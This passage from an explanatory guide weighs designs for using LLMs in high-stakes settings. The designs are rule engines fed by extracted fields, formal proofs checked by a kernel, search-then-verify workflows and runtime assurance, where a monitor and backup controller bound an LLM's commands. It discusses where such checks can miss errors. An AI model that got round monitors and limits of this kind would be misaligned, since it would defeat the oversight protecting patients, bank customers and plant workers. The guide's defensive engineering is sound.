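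Several redesigns don't rely on anyone judging a finished text. In one, the LLM extracts facts from documents into named fields, and a program called a rule engine makes the decision by applying written rules to those fields. For a loan, the LLM might extract the applicant's income and debt payments, and the engine might refuse the loan if the payments exceed 40% of income. The engine always makes the same decision for the same field values, and an auditor can see which rule it applied.

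Staff can compare each field with its source, which is easier than judging a whole memo. But if the LLM gets each of eight fields right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 8% of cases will have at least one wrong field. The rules can also be wrong or incomplete.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a product that applies this idea to checking answers. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a customer uploads a document containing its rules, such as the conditions for a mortgage. The service turns them into formal logic with named variables, and the customer reviews and tests the result. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into values for those variables. The service then uses logic to check whether the answer contradicts the rules. It reports the result but doesn't block anything, so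 the customer's software has to handle bad answers.

The service's logic is exact, but it can reach a logically valid conclusion about the wrong number if the language model mistranslates the text, for example by treating income after tax as income before tax. The service also ignores anything the variables don't cover. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. The check might accept the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

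AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The figure comes from the company that sells the product, and "up to" makes it a best case. It also doesn't show how often the product misses wrong answers, since a check that approved everything would detect 100% of correct responses. Buyers should therefore test the product on wrong answers to questions about their own rules.

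### The LLM writes something a program can prove correct

An LLM's mistakes matter less if a reliable program can reject them. In formal verification, a mathematical proof shows that software meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. A small program called a kernel checks every step of the proof. An LLM can produce hundreds of faulty proofs without harm, because the kernel will reject them.

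Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Because a fuzz test can try only some inputs, the researchers turned each test's expected result into a statement about every input up to a set size. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof checker verified them.

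EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. They show that each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. They assume a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Claude also fixed bugs along the way, but it couldn't complete proofs for some programs.

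The proofs don't show that the 123 libraries are free of other bugs. A library could return a wrong result without crashing, or fail when a program uses it in a way the tests don't cover. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, adds that multithreading, dynamic linking (loading other code as the program runs) and faulty hardware remain risks. Separately, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard. That is a stronger result than the absence of crashes, but it was possible only because zlib has a precise standard.

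People still have to check the specification. The proofs in the Anthropic project run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET, far more than anyone could read. If the kernel is sound, people need to read only the statements being proved. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, but the Signal figures support their argument.

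Faults can also come from outside the verified part. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen over a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs. The cause was a bug in an internal component that the library depended on.

A hospital could use this approach for a program that calculates doses from a patient's weight and kidney function. The LLM would write the program and its proof once, and would not be involved in calculating any patient's dose. The approach won't work for the discharge letter, which has no formal specification.

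### The LLM searches or drafts, and a person does the work independently

An LLM can also supply leads or background for someone who then works from the original sources. The specialists in the two Chinese hospitals used their chatbot's reports this way. The legal search tool STARA, which found provisions that government lawyers had missed, could be used the same way.

STARA also missed some provisions. Omissions are the main weakness of this design, because a person who opens every search result will catch a false one but won't notice a missing one. It is safest to keep the old search method and combine both sets of results. The design also saves less time than accepting a draft, so busy staff will be tempted to copy the LLM's text, and those who do are then reviewing its work instead of doing their own.

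### The LLM proposes and a fixed limit governs what happens

When an LLM issues commands to equipment, a separate device can limit what the equipment does. If the device only has to block named actions, an action gate like the bank's payment limit is enough. But physical equipment keeps moving after a command, so the device also has to predict what will happen next and have a safe response ready. Engineers call this design runtime assurance.

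The US Air Force's F-16 fighters use a run time assurance system to avoid hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up. The complex controller here was a person, but in the same design it can be a neural network or other software that engineers can't fully verify.

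A runtime-assurance system has a monitor, a switch and a simple backup controller. The complex controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state that would follow. The version in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) has a one-line rule:

command sent = proposed command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise, the backup command

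A system can be within its limits now and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still keep the system within its limits.

If the monitor, switch and backup work as designed, and the mathematical model matches the equipment closely enough, the system stays safe whatever the complex controller outputs. Engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the complex controller changes, which is a large advantage when that controller is an LLM, because its provider may change it without notice.

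ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard, applies the design to drones containing software that wasn't developed to aviation's usual standards, including AI. The safety parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. ASTM notes that the design won't fit every use. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it still requires some confidence in the complex controller, because a poor one could trigger the backup so often that the aircraft never completes its task.

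Runtime assurance suits commands much better than advice. Engineers can calculate the effects of a command to an aircraft and set numerical limits on it, and the backup is a known manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings. A discharge letter has no equivalent safe backup, because sending no letter can also harm the patient. The letter's effect also depends on how the patient reads each sentence, which no monitor can observe.

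### Three decisions

#### Summarising closed manufacturing deviations: deploy

An investigator at a drug maker wants to know whether a new deviation, such as an unexpected rise in pressure across a filter, resembles earlier ones. An LLM searches the closed investigations and summarises those that look related. The investigator opens the originals, decides on the cause and writes the report. The quality unit decides what happens to the batch.

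The draft Annex 22 allows LLMs in non-critical work, and this use can reasonably be considered non-critical as long as the investigator works from the originals. Errors are usually reversible because the batch can stay in quarantine during the investigation, which takes days or weeks.

The most serious error is failing to find a related deviation. The company can measure how often this happens by checking whether the LLM finds the earlier deviations cited in finished investigations. Suppose 100 investigations cite 300 earlier deviations, and the LLM finds 276 of them while the existing keyword search finds 240. The company should run both searches, since each may find records that the other misses. The citations aren't a perfect standard, because the original investigators may have missed some records too. The company can repeat the test on a fixed schedule and after every known change to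 the model.

If the company refused to deploy the language model, it would be left with a keyword search that misses 60 related records, compared with 24 for the model. An investigator who searches for "blocked filter" may not find a report about a "clogged" one, and a recurring fault could then spoil another batch.

The approval should cover only searching and summarising. An FDA draft guidance from January 2025, which Drapeau describes, has a similarly narrow scope and sets out seven steps for assessing a model's credibility for one defined context of use. The company should work through all four questions again before letting the LLM suggest causes or update records as an agent.

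#### Drafting a suspicious-activity report: restrict and redesign

US banks must report transactions they suspect involve crimes such as money laundering, generally within 30 days of detecting the grounds for suspicion. The report includes a written account of what happened. Bank regulators don't bar banks from using an LLM to draft this account, but the bank is responsible for the contents.

A wrong suspicious activity report can direct investigators at an innocent customer or hide the transaction that mattered. The bank can file a correction, but it can't undo what investigators have already done. The law also forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, so the customer can't dispute it and many errors will never come to light. The bank would therefore struggle to show a low error rate from complaints or corrections, and would have to audit reports against its own records instead.

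The bank should let the LLM draft the written account only after an investigator has decided to file a report. If the LLM made that decision and wrongly chose not to file, there would be no report for anyone to review. Software should insert names, account numbers, dates and amounts directly from the bank's records. If an LLM miscopied one transaction in 1,000, about 4% of reports that list 40 transactions would contain an error. The investigator should then check that the written account explains the suspicion and leaves out nothing important, which still requires judgement about the text. The deadline usually allows enough time for this check.

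The bank must also confirm that it can legally send such confidential material to an outside provider. Running a frozen model on the bank's own computers would avoid that problem and make changes easier to control.

If the bank refuses to use the model, it gives up a chance to save investigators' time. If it files 5,000 reports a year and each written account takes two hours, halving that time would free 5,000 hours a year, or about three investigators' work. Investigators could spend those hours tracing money, and fewer reports would be late. The bank should start with a small trial in which investigators check every report before filing, and expand it only if the audits support that.

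#### Issuing set-points to a chemical plant: refuse direct control

A set-point is a target that automatic equipment tries to maintain, such as a reactor temperature of 180 °C. Some reactions release more heat as they get hotter and can run out of control within minutes, so an operator may not have time to recognize a wrong set-point and reverse it.

The plant couldn't show that the LLM is reliable enough either. If nothing else prevented a dangerous temperature, the LLM would be performing a safety function. Showing by testing that it meets even the lowest IEC 61508 safety integrity level for continuous operation would take 34 years of running without a failure. The plant should therefore not let an LLM send set-points directly to the equipment.

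One option is a runtime-assurance design in which the LLM only proposes set-points and a monitor can hand control to a backup controller. Suppose a reactor must stay below 200 °C. When the backup starts full cooling, the temperature rises by up to another 12 °C before it falls, and the sensor may read 2 °C too low. The monitor therefore has to hand over control before the reading reaches 186 °C. If a cooling pump is out of service, the temperature will rise further, so the monitor needs a lower threshold.

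The monitor has to check the predicted state of the whole reactor, because temperature and cooling-flow set-points that are each within their limits can be dangerous together. The LLM must have no way to change the limits, and the plant still needs its independent emergency shutdown system. If engineers can't model the reaction well enough to predict when cooling will still work, they can't build a reliable monitor and should reject this design too.

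Even a safe design may not be worth building. Many plants already use numerical optimisers to choose set-points, and an LLM would have to do better than these to justify the extra work. A plant whose optimiser runs well loses little by refusing the LLM. If operators choose set-points by hand, refusing it does nothing to reduce their mistakes, but the plant can install the monitor and backup controller without an LLM. These would protect the reactor from a tired operator, as the F-16's system protected an unconscious pilot.
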